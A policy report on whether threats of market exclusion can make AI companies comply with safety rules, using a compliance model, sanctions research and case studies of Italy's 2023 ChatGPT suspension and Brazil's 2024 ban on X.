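# Is Market Exclusion a Credible Threat for Enforcing AI Safety Rules?

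## What market exclusion is and when a threat of it is believed

Market exclusion is a legal or technical bar on offering an AI model or service in a country or state. A government can threaten it, impose it for a few weeks or make it permanent. When the aim is to enforce safety rules, the government lifts the bar once the provider complies. A fine, by contrast, lets the company keep trading. Medicines regulators have controlled market access for decades by requiring makers to get approval before they can sell. Early proposals for regulating frontier models (the most capable of their time) would have let supervisors keep unsafe ones off the market.

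Governments without a large AI developer at home have the most reason to consider market exclusion. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer point out in *Global AI Governance* that the companies building the most advanced systems are headquartered in the United States, China, France and very few other countries. A regulator anywhere else cannot easily search a developer's offices or seize its servers, but it does control access to customers in its own market.

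A threat of exclusion is credible if the company believes that the government would exclude it for refusing to comply and would keep the exclusion in place. A bluff that the company believes is as effective as a sincere threat, so the government's real intentions matter only as far as the company can discern them. Even a ban that ministers fully intend to impose fails as a threat if the company thinks they are bluffing.

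### Forms of exclusion

The forms of market exclusion range roughly from mild to severe, depending on how much of a company's business they stop. A ban on using a product on government devices is at the mild end and does not affect the public. On 26 October 2026, Sweden's government blocked the browser versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude for its employees, according to Euronews' *Swedish government blocks ChatGPT and Claude. Here’s why* (2026). The block covers the prime minister's staff and the ministries, and anyone who tries to open either chatbot is redirected to Microsoft's Copilot, according to Il Post's *Il governo svedese ha bloccato l'accesso ad alcuni servizi di intelligenza artificiale* (2026). The government said some employees had been using AI services from companies that had no agreement with the state to protect the information employees shared. It had approved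 Copilot after a risk assessment and extra safeguards.

Even this small ban deliberately exempts some staff, who keep access to ChatGPT and Claude through an internal platform called Intric, according to InternetUA's *Уряд Швеції заблокував ChatGPT і Claude на службових комп’ютерах* (2026), which draws on Swedish public radio and television. The same offices had already blocked the Chinese model DeepSeek. Sweden's tax agency and its National Board of Institutional Care have similar blocks, and the debt-enforcement agency is considering one. OpenAI and Anthropic probably stand to lose little revenue. Any pressure the ban exerts comes from the implied conditions for restoring access, which are an agreement with the state and a risk assessment like Copilot's.

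App-store removal limits the public's access to an app. The government orders Apple or Google to stop offering it in the country, so new users cannot install it. People who already have the app usually keep it, at least until it needs an update, and the website still works. App stores are intermediaries, businesses between provider and user that a government can order to cut access. Other intermediaries include cloud companies, model-hosting sites and internet providers.

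Suspending one feature, such as image generation, takes it away from existing users as well as new ones but leaves the rest of the service running. This can cost the company less than removal from the app stores if the feature earns little. It appeals to regulators because it targets the harm without affecting people who use the service for something else.

A network block is an order to internet providers to stop their customers from reaching the service. It affects the whole service at once, but users can get around it with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their traffic through another country. Governments have long experience with blocking online gambling sites. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold note in *AI regulation* that blocking such sites is possible but difficult, and may require a country to centralize its internet provision.

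A ban on sale goes furthest, because it makes it unlawful to offer the model through any channel, including business contracts and an API, the interface through which other software uses the model. Individuals may get around the ban with a VPN, but a bank is unlikely to build its customer service on a product that its own regulator has outlawed. Companies often carry out such bans themselves by geoblocking, which means refusing users who appear to be in the country. They also geoblock without a ban when they would rather leave a market than meet its rules.

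All of these forms work best on a hosted model, which runs on servers its provider controls. Users send requests over the internet and get back answers, but never hold the model itself. The provider can block a country, change a filter overnight or close an account, so a government needs to persuade only the provider. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, and run the model on suitable hardware. Once the parameters are released, the developer cannot switch off or change the copies others hold, even if it later makes concessions. A ban can still reach businesses and hosting sites, but much less of what happens on private machines.

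### A model of the threat

Lancieri and his co-authors treat regulation as a game in which a government sets a rule and each company then complies, evades the rule by moving its operations abroad, or withdraws. The government in turn tolerates the evasion or tightens the regime. A simpler version, with one threat and one company, is enough to compare the cases here. The company complies if

C < p × (1 − leakage) × V × T

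C is the cost of complying, which consists of engineering work, delay, and sales lost because the changed product appeals to fewer people. p is the company's estimate of the chance that the government imposes and sustains the exclusion. V is the yearly profit from the market, and T is the expected length of the exclusion in years. Leakage is the share of use that continues anyway, through circumvention, resellers, or copies already held.

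The government carries out its threat if

safety gain + reputation for firmness > loss to users + political cost + foreign retaliation

The reputation term is what the government gains in later disputes by having kept its word. How much users lose depends on how easily they can switch to another service and whether that service is safer.

Both conditions affect p, the probability that the government would carry out its threat. A company estimates p by considering what exclusion would mean for the government. The more a country's people and firms rely on a model, the larger V becomes and the more the company has to lose. But that reliance also lowers p, because exclusion would hurt users more and be politically harder for the government. A very large market therefore does not by itself make a threat believable.

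In an invented example, a market earns the company $200 million a year, an exclusion would last half a year, leakage would be 20% and compliance would cost $30 million. A certain exclusion would cost the company 0.8 × $200 million × 0.5, or $80 million. The company complies if p is above 0.375, the point at which the expected loss equals the cost of compliance. The expected loss is $40 million at p = 0.5, so the company complies, but it falls to $24 million at p = 0.3, which is too little to make compliance worthwhile. The table adds two variations.

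| Chance of exclusion (p) | Leakage | Length in years (T) | Expected loss | Complies at C = $30 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 0.5 | $40 million | Yes |
| 0.3 | 20% | 0.5 | $24 million | No |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.5 | $25 million | No |
| 0.3 | 20% | 1 | $48 million | Yes |

Leakage can make the threat ineffective. If it reaches 70%, a six-month exclusion costs the company only $30 million even if it is certain to happen, so no show of resolve will change the company's decision. A government that few people believe can compensate by threatening a longer exclusion, provided the company does not think the longer one is even less likely. The formula assumes that leaked use keeps earning money at the old rate. This is true of a subscriber who pays through a VPN, but if someone runs a copy that earns the developer nothing, the company loses more than the formula gives.

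### What the model leaves out

The largest omission is the risk that other countries copy the ban. At p = 0.3, the company in the example refuses to comply. If a ban, once imposed, also had a one-in-ten chance of spreading to other markets worth $1 billion a year, for the same half year and with the same leakage, the expected loss would rise by $12 million to $36 million, and the company would comply. A small country whose regulators others follow may therefore have more leverage than the company's sales there suggest.

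Hacker and his co-authors think most countries need this kind of help, because only a handful of states, which they call "regulatory oligarchs", can enforce their rules abroad. They argue that the rest can influence foreign developers only by cooperating, and they recommend coalitions that work through international technical standards. Lancieri and colleagues are less hopeful that countries' rules will converge. They expect a mixture of fragmentation and occasional cooperation, because too much is at stake for countries to let others set the rules. If they are right, a company can often expect that a ban in one country won't spread to others.

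A company may also resist a rule more strongly if other governments might imitate it. Conceding to one government shows others what the company will give up, so complying may cost far more than the engineering work. In the model, the company's losses end when the ban ends, but users who have moved to a rival may not come back. The model also leaves out the option of withdrawing from the market. A company can leave if it finds the rule too costly and the market too small, and the product is then excluded without becoming any safer.

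### Why the bans on record mislead

If we judge the threat of market exclusion by the bans that governments have imposed, we will probably underestimate how well it works, because a successful threat usually leaves no ban to observe. Scholars of economic sanctions, in which governments cut trade with another country to change its policies, have struggled with this problem for decades.

Drezner's *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003) sets out the game that most theories of sanctions share. A sender government makes a demand and threatens to disrupt trade. If the target complies, the game ends. If the target refuses, the sender either backs down or imposes sanctions, which hurt both sides. Suppose both sides are rational, know each other's payoffs and can divide what is in dispute in any proportion. A target that would rather concede than suffer sanctions then concedes at once, and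 a sender that would back down never makes the threat, so every threat succeeds and no sender imposes sanctions.

Governments do impose sanctions, so at least one of those assumptions must fail. Drezner borrows three explanations from James Fearon's work on why states go to war: each side may hide its resolve, one side may be unable to commit to a bargain, or the disputed issue may be impossible to divide. All three have counterparts in AI regulation. A company cannot know how long a regulator will hold out. The regulator may doubt that the company will keep a promised filter on after the ban lifts. A demand to withdraw a model entirely leaves little room for compromise.

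This creates a selection problem. The targets that most fear sanctions give in before they are imposed, so a list of imposed sanctions consists mostly of targets that expected to withstand them. In the standard dataset of the time, compiled by Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott, Drezner found only five cases out of 116 that ended at the threat stage. The compilers had rated four of those five as complete successes, compared with a success rate of 34% across their whole survey. To find more threats, Drezner turned to American disputes over trade barriers, labor standards and environmental protection, where threats are easier to observe. A significant number ended before the United States imposed sanctions, and those cases produced significantly larger concessions than the cases in which it did impose them. These disputes are closer to the case of AI safety rules than an embargo over a war would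 be, since the demand is for a change in regulation or practice.

*Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi 2014) describes a larger dataset, TIES, which covers 1,412 cases. Senders imposed sanctions in 845 of them and only threatened to in the other 567. If negotiated settlements count as successes, 576 cases succeeded, which is 41% of the total or 56% of the cases with a known outcome. Of those successes, 262 came at the threat stage and 314 after imposition. Threats therefore produced 45% of the successes, a large share but not the majority that Drezner's theory predicts.

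Threats succeeded in 46% of threat-only cases (262 of 567), and sanctions succeeded in 37% of the cases where they were imposed (314 of 845). Comparing these rates makes threats look more effective than they are, because every threat that failed and led to sanctions is counted in the second group. *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness* (Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues, 2013) gives a better sense of the odds, using an earlier version of the data that covers 1971 to 2000. Its counts imply that 332 of 664 threats ended in sanctions, so at most half worked as threats alone.

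Other threats never enter the data. Morgan and colleagues found their cases by searching news archives and indexes, which miss warnings delivered in private. Drezner notes that the target often wants to hide that it gave in, and the sender that it backed down. Morgan and colleagues also left out standing threats, such as a law that promises sanctions against any state that sponsors terrorism, unless a state was in breach. They reasoned that most such threats are irrelevant to most countries, and that counting them all would vastly overstate how well threats work. An AI law with exclusion among its penalties is a standing threat. Some companies obey it because of the penalty and others would have behaved the same way without it, but outsiders can't tell which are which.

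The evidence on what makes threats succeed fits the company's side of the model fairly well. Bapat and colleagues took 18 factors from earlier studies and ran a regression for every possible combination, 262,143 in all. Two factors robustly predicted success for both threats and imposed sanctions: a heavy cost to the target and the involvement of an international institution. The cost to the sender had no systematic effect. The study behind *Replication Data for: Success of Economic Sanctions Threats*, a University of Amsterdam dataset, likewise found threats much more effective when the target had more to lose. It also found that threats did better relative to imposed sanctions when the target was less uncertain about the sender, and when the sender's leaders would suffer more politically at home for making an empty threat. Both conditions would tend to raise p for a government that intends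 to carry out its threat.

Research on joint sanctions suggests that separate national bans, even if countries copy one another, may worry a company less than one coordinated decision. In the TIES data, the target gave in at least partly in 51% of cases with several senders and 31% of cases with one. But when Bapat and his co-authors controlled for other factors, the number of senders had no systematic effect, while action through an institution still did. These findings are only weak evidence about companies, because a company can leave the dispute by closing a branch office, which a state under sanctions cannot do.

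### Six questions for each case

There are too few AI cases, and the sample is too biased, for a count of wins and losses to be very informative. This report instead applies the same six questions to each case.

1. What did the company concede? A change to the product counts for more than a promise or a new notice on a website, and some concessions only repeat what the company had already planned.
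2. Did the concession last after the pressure ended?
3. How much use continued during the exclusion, and by what route? A surge in VPN sign-ups is weaker evidence than a measured count of users.
4. What did users lose, and where did they go? If they moved to a less safe service, the exclusion may have worked against its purpose.
5. What did the exclusion cost the company, in this market and in any others that followed?
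6. How did voters, courts and foreign governments react? Their reaction affects whether the government could keep the ban in place, and whether the next company will believe it.

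## Italy's suspension of ChatGPT in 2023

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, Garante Privacy, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. ChatGPT was four months old and had 1.8 million monthly users there. OpenAI cut off Italian users almost immediately, spent four weeks working on the regulator's conditions and reopened the service on 28 April. The episode was only a qualified success for market exclusion, because most of OpenAI's concessions were easy to make and a court has since overturned the fine that followed.

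### The order and the geoblock

Garante Privacy opened its inquiry after press reports of a bug, according to *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), its later decision fining OpenAI. On 20 March, ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. The bug also exposed subscribers' names, email addresses and the last four digits of their payment cards, and may have affected 440 people in Italy.

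The authority suspected four wider breaches of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. OpenAI had not properly told people what it did with their data, including people who had never used ChatGPT but whose details appeared in its training data. It had no evident legal basis for training on that data. ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about real people. OpenAI also did not check users' ages, although its terms barred children under 13.

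The authority's president issued the order alone, as an emergency measure, and the board ratified it on 8 April, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). The order used a GDPR power to limit how a company processes data. It did not formally ban ChatGPT, but a chatbot cannot work without processing its users' accounts and messages, so OpenAI could not lawfully keep serving Italy. The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, and the company had 20 days to report its steps to comply, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

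OpenAI blocked access from Italy itself and offered to cooperate. This spared the regulator the technical work of a network block, but it also let OpenAI decide how strict the block would be. At the start of 2025, the regulator used the same kind of order against the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek (Garante Privacy, 2026).

### Nine conditions, two of them about safety

On 11 April the authority offered to suspend its order if OpenAI met nine conditions. The table groups them by subject.

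| Demand | Kind | Deadline in 2023 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain how it trains on personal data, and show the notice before sign-up | Privacy | 30 April | Published a new notice and linked it from the home, login and sign-up pages |
| Let people object to the use of their data, and have errors corrected or deleted | Privacy | 30 April | Added online forms for objections and deletion, and said it was still researching correction |
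| Stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training | Privacy | 30 April | Relied on "legitimate interest" instead |
| Ask every user's age | Safety | 30 April | Asked new users for a date of birth and existing users for a declaration |
| Plan real age verification, for use by 30 September | Safety | 31 May | Hired Yoti, an age-checking company |
| Run an information campaign in Italian mass media, with content agreed in advance | Privacy | 15 May | Ran newspaper notices and an interview without that agreement |

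Only the two age conditions dealt with safety, in the sense of harm from the model's answers. The authority worried that children would get answers unsuited to their stage of development. None of the nine conditions required OpenAI to test the model for dangerous abilities, retrain it or remove a feature. The condition closest to the model itself was about correcting false statements, and OpenAI did not fully solve that problem. It later told the authority that when it could not correct a fact about someone, it kept that person's information out of ChatGPT's answers altogether.

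The first age check was weak because it relied on users to tell the truth. It admitted 13- to 17-year-olds who said a parent had agreed. The later check was a real change to the product. Yoti estimated a user's age from a selfie, with an average error of 1.79 years, or checked an identity document or credit card. OpenAI maintained that the law required neither check and that it was complying voluntarily.

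OpenAI had started work on some of the privacy concessions before the order. It told the authority that it had begun documenting its legal basis in January 2023, put an opt-out form online in February and amended its privacy policy on 14 March. The order probably sped up this work and extended it to people who did not use ChatGPT.

OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met all the conditions due by the end of the month. It did worse on the media campaign, which was due after ChatGPT was back online. On 15 May the newspaper *La Repubblica* ran an interview with Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, and OpenAI placed notices in that paper and *La Stampa*. Three days later the authority objected that OpenAI had not agreed the interview or the notices with it beforehand. OpenAI then proposed television and radio messages, which the authority judged unlikely to reach enough people.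 By then the authority would have needed a new order to suspend the service again. It had reserved the right to issue one, but opened penalty proceedings instead.

### The fine and its annulment

The authority announced a €15 million fine in December 2024, about 1.6% of OpenAI's worldwide turnover for 2023. Of this, €9 million was for the failings over transparency, legal basis and age checks, and €320,000 was for not reporting the March 2023 bug to the authority. The remaining €5.68 million, more than a third of the total, was for the mishandled media campaign. The authority also ordered a new six-month campaign and referred the question of ChatGPT's accuracy to its Irish counterpart.

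OpenAI appealed, and in March 2025 the Tribunale di Roma, the court of first instance, suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). The authority later removed its decision from its website, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the authority's decision entirely.

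The court based the annulment on jurisdiction. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with its only EU office in one country deals mainly with that country's regulator. OpenAI had no EU office when ChatGPT launched, so every national authority could act against it. It set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the Italian order, and the Irish regulator formally recognized it on 15 February 2024. The Italian authority argued that it could still punish breaches completed before that date. The court disagreed, holding that when a company's office changes, any case without a final decision moves to the new country's regulator, whether or not the breach has ended.

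The judge therefore never decided whether OpenAI had broken the law, as the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga pointed out in an article reported in PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*. The judgment also did not annul the 2023 suspension. The judge noted that any national authority may still take provisional measures when people's rights urgently need protection, an exception that did not cover the fine. A regulator outside Ireland can therefore still threaten a company like OpenAI with a short emergency ban, but will find it harder to impose its own penalty afterwards.

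The ban was a much more effective means of pressure than the fine. It produced most of the changes in 29 days, while the fine had achieved nothing almost three years after the original order. An appeal can freeze a fine while the company keeps trading, but a company that challenges a ban stays out of the market unless a judge suspends the ban.

### What the ban cost software developers

Italy lost ChatGPT suddenly while its neighbors kept it, which gave economists a rare natural experiment. Three studies use minute-by-minute records of public activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Each compares the change in Italy with the change in similar countries over the same days.

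Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed 8,193 programmers, 1,786 in Italy and the rest in Austria and France. Their preferred measure was the release, a finished version of a program that others can download. Among programmers who listed an employer or other organization, the chance of publishing a release on a given day was about 2.4%. It fell by 1.2 percentage points, or roughly half, in Italy on the first two working days of the ban. The difference was not significant over the next three working days in the sample.

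The 50% figure is less dramatic than it sounds because releases are rare and broader counts of coding activity did not change significantly. Programmers who listed no organization showed no effect.

The same economists replaced this paper a year later with a larger one. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, covered more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and used several measures of output. They found no significant overall change in the first four working days, apart from a fall in the number of users closing "issues", which are reported bugs and requests. The average hid a split by experience:

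- Less experienced users, whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days. Project owners also accepted a larger share of their proposed changes.
- Experienced users' total output barely moved, but they closed fewer issues, which the economists treat as routine work. When the economists compared people working on the same project, experienced users' output did fall.

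Losing ChatGPT seems to have helped the beginners. The economists suggest that ChatGPT often wrote faulty code in early 2023, and that beginners lost time to errors they could not spot. They also say it may simply have been a distraction.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They tracked 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the ban, four during it and four after. They measured productivity by adding up new projects, code changes and proposals to merge code. Productivity fell by 8.7% in the first week and by 6.4% over the whole ban. Among the newest quarter of users, it fell by 15.2% and had not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT returned, while more experienced groups showed no significant decline.

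The length of the study may explain part of the disagreement, since four days is a short time in software development. It cannot explain all of it, because Bonabi and colleagues found an overall fall in the first week too. The two teams also defined beginners differently and chose different comparison countries. The 2024 paper describes the rival chatbots Claude and Bard as still accessible during the ban, whereas Bonabi and colleagues say both launched in Europe after it. The evidence supports the conclusion that the ban caused some developers modest short-term harm, but it does not establish which ones.

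### How many people kept access

Italians looked for ways around the block. In their 2023 paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky compared Google searches about VPNs in Italy with an estimate, based on other EU countries, of what they would have been without the ban. On the first working day, searches were 52 percentage points above the estimate on Google's index, and the gap averaged 21 points over the week. The results for Tor, a network that hides where a user is connecting from, were mixed. The number of people connecting through its unlisted entry points, called bridges, rose by about 9%, while ordinary Tor use did not change significantly.

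None of these figures measures leakage. Google's index shows how popular a search is relative to other searches, so a rise of 52 points does not mean that 52% of users bought a VPN. One person may search ten times and never install anything, and someone who already has a VPN doesn't need to search. The searches faded over the following three days, either because people had succeeded or because they had given up. Even with a VPN, a user could be blocked from ChatGPT. The economists had no daily data on VPN use, and they note that many employers forbid VPNs on work devices.

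Leakage also distorts the estimates of what the ban cost. The studies compare all Italian developers in their samples with all the foreign ones, because they cannot see who used ChatGPT. If people who kept access lost nothing, then

measured fall = share who used ChatGPT × (1 − leakage) × fall among users who lost it

Suppose, for illustration, that half of developers used ChatGPT and 40% of those kept access. A measured fall of 6.4% would then imply a fall of about 21% among those who lost access. If none had kept access, the same measurement would imply a fall of about 13%. A small measured fall can therefore mean either that ChatGPT was not very useful or that the ban did not stop people from using it.

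Bonabi and colleagues tried to limit this problem by looking only at the first week, assuming few people would have set up a VPN by then. That assumption is doubtful because search interest in VPNs peaked on the first working day. The first days also introduce an error in the other direction, because time spent finding a workaround counts as lost output. That loss is a one-off effect of the block and doesn't reflect the chatbot's value. In their first paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky attributed the early drop in releases mainly to this lost time.

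People in Italy could still use other AI tools without circumventing the suspension. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built with OpenAI's technology, kept working throughout. Bonabi and colleagues found similar losses in programming languages that Copilot supported and those it didn't, so they doubt that many developers switched to it.

These numbers are a poor guide to what a country would lose by excluding an AI model in 2026. The free version of ChatGPT then ran on GPT-3.5, and people mostly used it by typing questions and copying out the answers. One test cited in the 2024 paper found that 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were wrong. Few firms had had time to build the product into their operations, and many users could put off a task for the four weeks of the ban. A company that now hands whole projects to AI agents would have much more to rebuild, but it would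 also have more alternatives, including models it could run itself. Losing one provider might therefore do little harm even now, while losing all of them could do far more harm than Italy's ban did.

### Why OpenAI complied

OpenAI did not have to guess whether Italy would block ChatGPT, because the block was already in force. The only uncertainty was how long it would last, and OpenAI could end it by publishing notices, building some forms and asking for dates of birth, without changing what ChatGPT could do. A demand to withhold a new model or remove a valuable feature would have been a much harder test of whether the threat of exclusion works.

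Lost Italian revenue is a weaker explanation. OpenAI's worldwide revenue in 2023 was about $1.03 billion. If Italy had contributed an illustrative 2% of that, four weeks without Italian customers would have cost about $1.6 million. That might have covered the cost of the forms, but it would hardly have worried the company.

The risk that other countries would follow Italy probably mattered more. Until Ireland took over as lead regulator, any EU authority could have issued a similar order under the same law. The Tribunale di Roma noted in its judgment that several did open cases over the same conduct before passing them to Ireland. OpenAI was also new to this kind of dispute. It told the Italian authority that it had not expected to run a major consumer service and that it was a small research organization with limited resources. A long fight in its first months in Europe would have put a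 much larger market than Italy's at risk.

OpenAI's choice of where to make each concession fits this reading. IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* reports that OpenAI offered people across the EU the new form for refusing the use of their personal data in training. The form cost OpenAI little and addressed a complaint that any other regulator could have raised. OpenAI introduced the Yoti age checks only in Italy. They were more of a burden on users and might have turned some away.

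## Brazil's suspension of X in 2024

On 30 August 2024, Justice Alexandre de Moraes of Brazil's Supreme Federal Court suspended the social network X, formerly Twitter, throughout the country. OpenAI had cooperated with Italy from the first day, but Elon Musk, who controls X, had said in April that the company would stop obeying Brazilian orders to block accounts, and had called Moraes a dictator. By the time the ban ended 39 days later, X had met all of the court's conditions. The dispute was about speech on a social network, but the case is a rare test of exclusion against a company that had publicly refused to comply.

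### From a blocking order to a national ban

The dispute grew out of criminal inquiries into online campaigns by supporters of Jair Bolsonaro, the former president, who had stormed Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace in January 2023. Some of the accounts at issue had harassed a federal police officer who worked on Moraes's investigations and published photographs of the officer's family, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). Moraes (2024) set out what followed in the vote he put to a panel of the court:

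- 7 August: Moraes gave X two hours to block the accounts of nine people, one of them a teenager, or pay R$50,000 (about $9,000) a day. Google and Meta obeyed their own blocking orders on time.
- 16 August: X had still not complied, and court staff could not reach its legal representative. Moraes threatened her with arrest and a daily fine of R$20,000.
- 17 August: X announced that it was closing its Brazilian operations to protect its staff. The service stayed online.
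- 24 August: Moraes ruled that X belonged to the same economic group as Starlink, the satellite internet provider owned by Musk's company SpaceX. That made Starlink jointly liable for X's fines.
- 28 August: He gave Musk and X 24 hours to name a new representative, which Brazilian law requires of foreign companies, or face suspension. They did not.
- 30 August: He suspended X until it obeyed every order, paid its fines and named a representative.

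Moraes ordered internet providers, mobile networks and the operators of Brazil's main data links to block X. He also told Apple and Google to remove X and several VPN apps from their stores, but shelved that part the same day to spare other companies needless disruption. He kept a fine of R$50,000 a day for anyone who reached X through a VPN. According to Fortune (2024), the average Brazilian worker earns R$2,979 a month, so one day's fine came to about 17 months' pay.

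The panel upheld the ban unanimously on 2 September. ABC News' *Musk's Starlink backtracks and will comply with judge's order to block X* reports that Starlink at first refused to block X for its own customers, then backed down. On 11 September Moraes ordered the banks to transfer R$18.35 million from the frozen accounts of X and Starlink to the treasury. He released the accounts once the banks had paid, according to JURIST's *Brazil justice unblocks X and Starlink bank accounts* (2024).

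X then came back for about two days without permission. An update to its app let Brazilians reach it through Cloudflare, a company that relays traffic for many websites. An association of internet providers complained that its members could not block the new addresses without disrupting other services, and advised them to wait for instructions. The large networks Vivo and Claro kept X blocked, but users could reach it through small regional companies, which supply 53% of Brazil's fiber connections, according to La Página. On 19 September the court set a new fine of R$5 million, about $900,000, for each day that X defied the suspension, according to JURIST's *Brazil Supreme Court fines X over noncompliance with suspension order* (2024).

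### What X conceded and paid

By 21 September X had named a representative and suspended the accounts, according to Brasil de Fato. It also accepted fines of about R$28.6 million ($5.2 million), made up of about R$18 million already taken from the frozen accounts, R$10 million for the two days of unauthorized access, and R$300,000 imposed on its representative (Richter, 2024, *X informs Supreme Court of commitment to pay BRL 28.6M in fines*). Starlink had to drop its appeal against the fines, according to BTW Media's *X faces additional $1.9M fine to end ban in Brazil*.

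X sent the money to the wrong bank account, which delayed the platform's return by a few days (Global Voices, *Brazil's Supreme Court lifts suspension of X after Musk backs down*). The court confirmed payment on 7 October, and Moraes lifted the ban the next day.

These concessions met the court's demands in full, but the demands were narrow. Human Rights Watch notes that Musk had dismissed nearly all of the Brazilian staff responsible for moderating content. Moraes let X return without rehiring them or changing how it ranks posts. X could have avoided the ban by blocking nine people's accounts, which would have taken almost no technical work. Brazil's prosecutor general cited a press report that Musk had quietly obeyed hundreds of removal orders from India and Turkey. For Musk, the main drawback of complying was probably the embarrassment of giving in to a judge he had insulted.

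A list of bans would miss the court's success with Google and Meta. All three companies received blocking orders, and only X refused.

X did not fully cooperate afterward. In February 2025 Moraes fined X R$8.1 million, about $1.4 million, for withholding the registration details of an account linked to the far-right blogger Allan dos Santos, according to JURIST's *Brazil Supreme Federal Court justice fines X $1.4M for non-compliance* (2025). X's conduct over its chatbot Grok later led to blocks in Southeast Asia. Brazil has since used a narrower form of exclusion against Discord, a chat service. Its data protection authority made Discord suspend video and live streaming for Brazilian users to protect minors, according to TechRadar's *Proton VPN usage spikes in Brazil amid Discord feature block*.

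### Who stayed on X

Nobody knows exactly how many Brazilians used X before the ban. Latschan (2024), in *After Brazil's X ban, what social media alternatives exist?*, puts the number at 21.5 million. The figure used in a Senate hearing was 22 million, and Fortune's estimate is 40 million. The percentages below assume 22 million. If the true figure was 40 million, the percentages would be a little over half as large.

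VPN companies reported surges in demand. Proton VPN told TechRadar that sign-ups were 1,840% above normal over the first weekend (*VPN usage soars in Brazil after the ban on X*). The figure is hard to interpret without knowing the normal number of sign-ups, and Proton VPN has a commercial interest in reporting high demand.

Counts of activity on X itself are more useful. The Getulio Vargas Foundation (FGV), a Brazilian university and research institute, measured political discussion on the platform in FGV Comunicação Rio's *Após queda no volume de postagens, debate político no X*. It counted an average of 140,000 political posts and 82,000 active users a day in the first eight days of the ban. There were 616,000 political posts a day the month before, so about 23% of political posting continued.

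Dividing those 82,000 people by 22 million gives 0.4%, which understates leakage because FGV counted only people who posted about politics, and most users of a social network read far more than they post. The 23% figure probably overstates it, because people who argue about politics online had an unusually strong reason to get around the ban. Some of the posts may also have come from Brazilians abroad, who did not need a VPN.

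In *The Partisan Effects of Social Media Bans*, Ventura, Barrie and colleagues (2026) examined which users got around the ban. They started with 14 million Portuguese-language posts containing links, all from the 90 days before the ban. They used the news sites each person shared to estimate whether that person leaned left or right. Their estimates for news outlets correlated closely with survey-based measures (0.85). They then collected about 6.7 million posts made by 7,471 politically engaged users from June to December 2024.

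The statistical model compares each user's posting with their own posting in June, and removes changes that affected everyone on a given day. The ratio of right-leaning to left-leaning users' activity was 5.8 times as high during the ban as in June. For example, if both groups had posted 100 times a day in June and the left-leaning group fell to 10 posts a day, the right-leaning group would have fallen to 58.

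Ventura and colleagues attribute the gap to what each group gained from staying. Using X during the ban signaled defiance of the court, which appealed to Bolsonaro's supporters and put off their opponents. As people on the left stopped posting, the left-wing users who remained had fewer allies to talk to and less reason to stay.

According to an online summary of the study, *The partisan effects of social media bans*, 2,346 of 7,291 users who had been active before the ban posted nothing during it, so about two-thirds posted at least once. Some may have posted in September, when X was briefly available without a VPN. The table combines these figures with FGV's.

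| Measure | Before the ban | During the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political posts per day (FGV) | 616,000 | 140,000 | 482,000 |
| Posts per day by engaged users (Ventura and colleagues) | about 37,000 | about 11,000 | not given |
| Right-leaning users' share of likes (Ventura and colleagues) | 73% | 90% | 80% |

Activity on X recovered more slowly than access did. In the month after X returned, FGV counted 22% fewer political posts a day than in the month before the ban. Over the longer period from 8 October to 11 December, the daily average was 15% below that of January to August. The gap narrowed partly because of dramatic news, including an attack on the Supreme Court and a police operation over the alleged coup plot, so the recovery may be a poor measure of how many people had come back.

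Ventura and colleagues found that 9% of the engaged users never returned, and that X was still more conservative three months later. The right's share of likes remained seven points higher, but the political slant of shared news had almost returned to its earlier level. The two camps had begun to diverge in mid-August, before the ban, so some of the change came from the political quarrel rather than the ban.

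The ban worked better on people who already respected the court than on supporters of the movement whose accounts the court wanted to remove. An AI ban might divide users in the same way if it became a partisan issue. More users might also evade a ban on a chatbot than evaded the ban on X, because a chatbot, unlike a social network, is just as useful to someone reaching it through a VPN when everyone else has left.

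### Where the others went

Bluesky, a smaller network that works much like X, made the most visible gains. It added 2.6 million users in the days after the ban, more than 85% of them Brazilian, according to EMARKETER's *Bluesky surges to 10 million users following X's ban*. That is at least 2.2 million people, or about 10% of X's Brazilian users. The new users were active at first. Bluesky users left 104.6 million likes between 30 August and 2 September, compared with 13 million in a similar period a month earlier, according to Engadget's *Bluesky added over 2 million Brazilian users*. Others went to Threads, Meta's rival to X.

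Sign-ups can overstate how many users switch networks for good. Musk's purchase of Twitter led many Brazilians to join the Indian network Koo in November 2022. *How Language, Culture, and Geography shape Online Dialogue* (Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli, 2024) found that half of Koo's Brazilian users had stopped using it within 16 days of joining. *Echo Chambers After the Ban* (2025), an earlier presentation by Ventura and colleagues, left for later research the question of where X's users went, so nobody has shown how many of Bluesky's new users stopped using X for good.

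### Why X gave in

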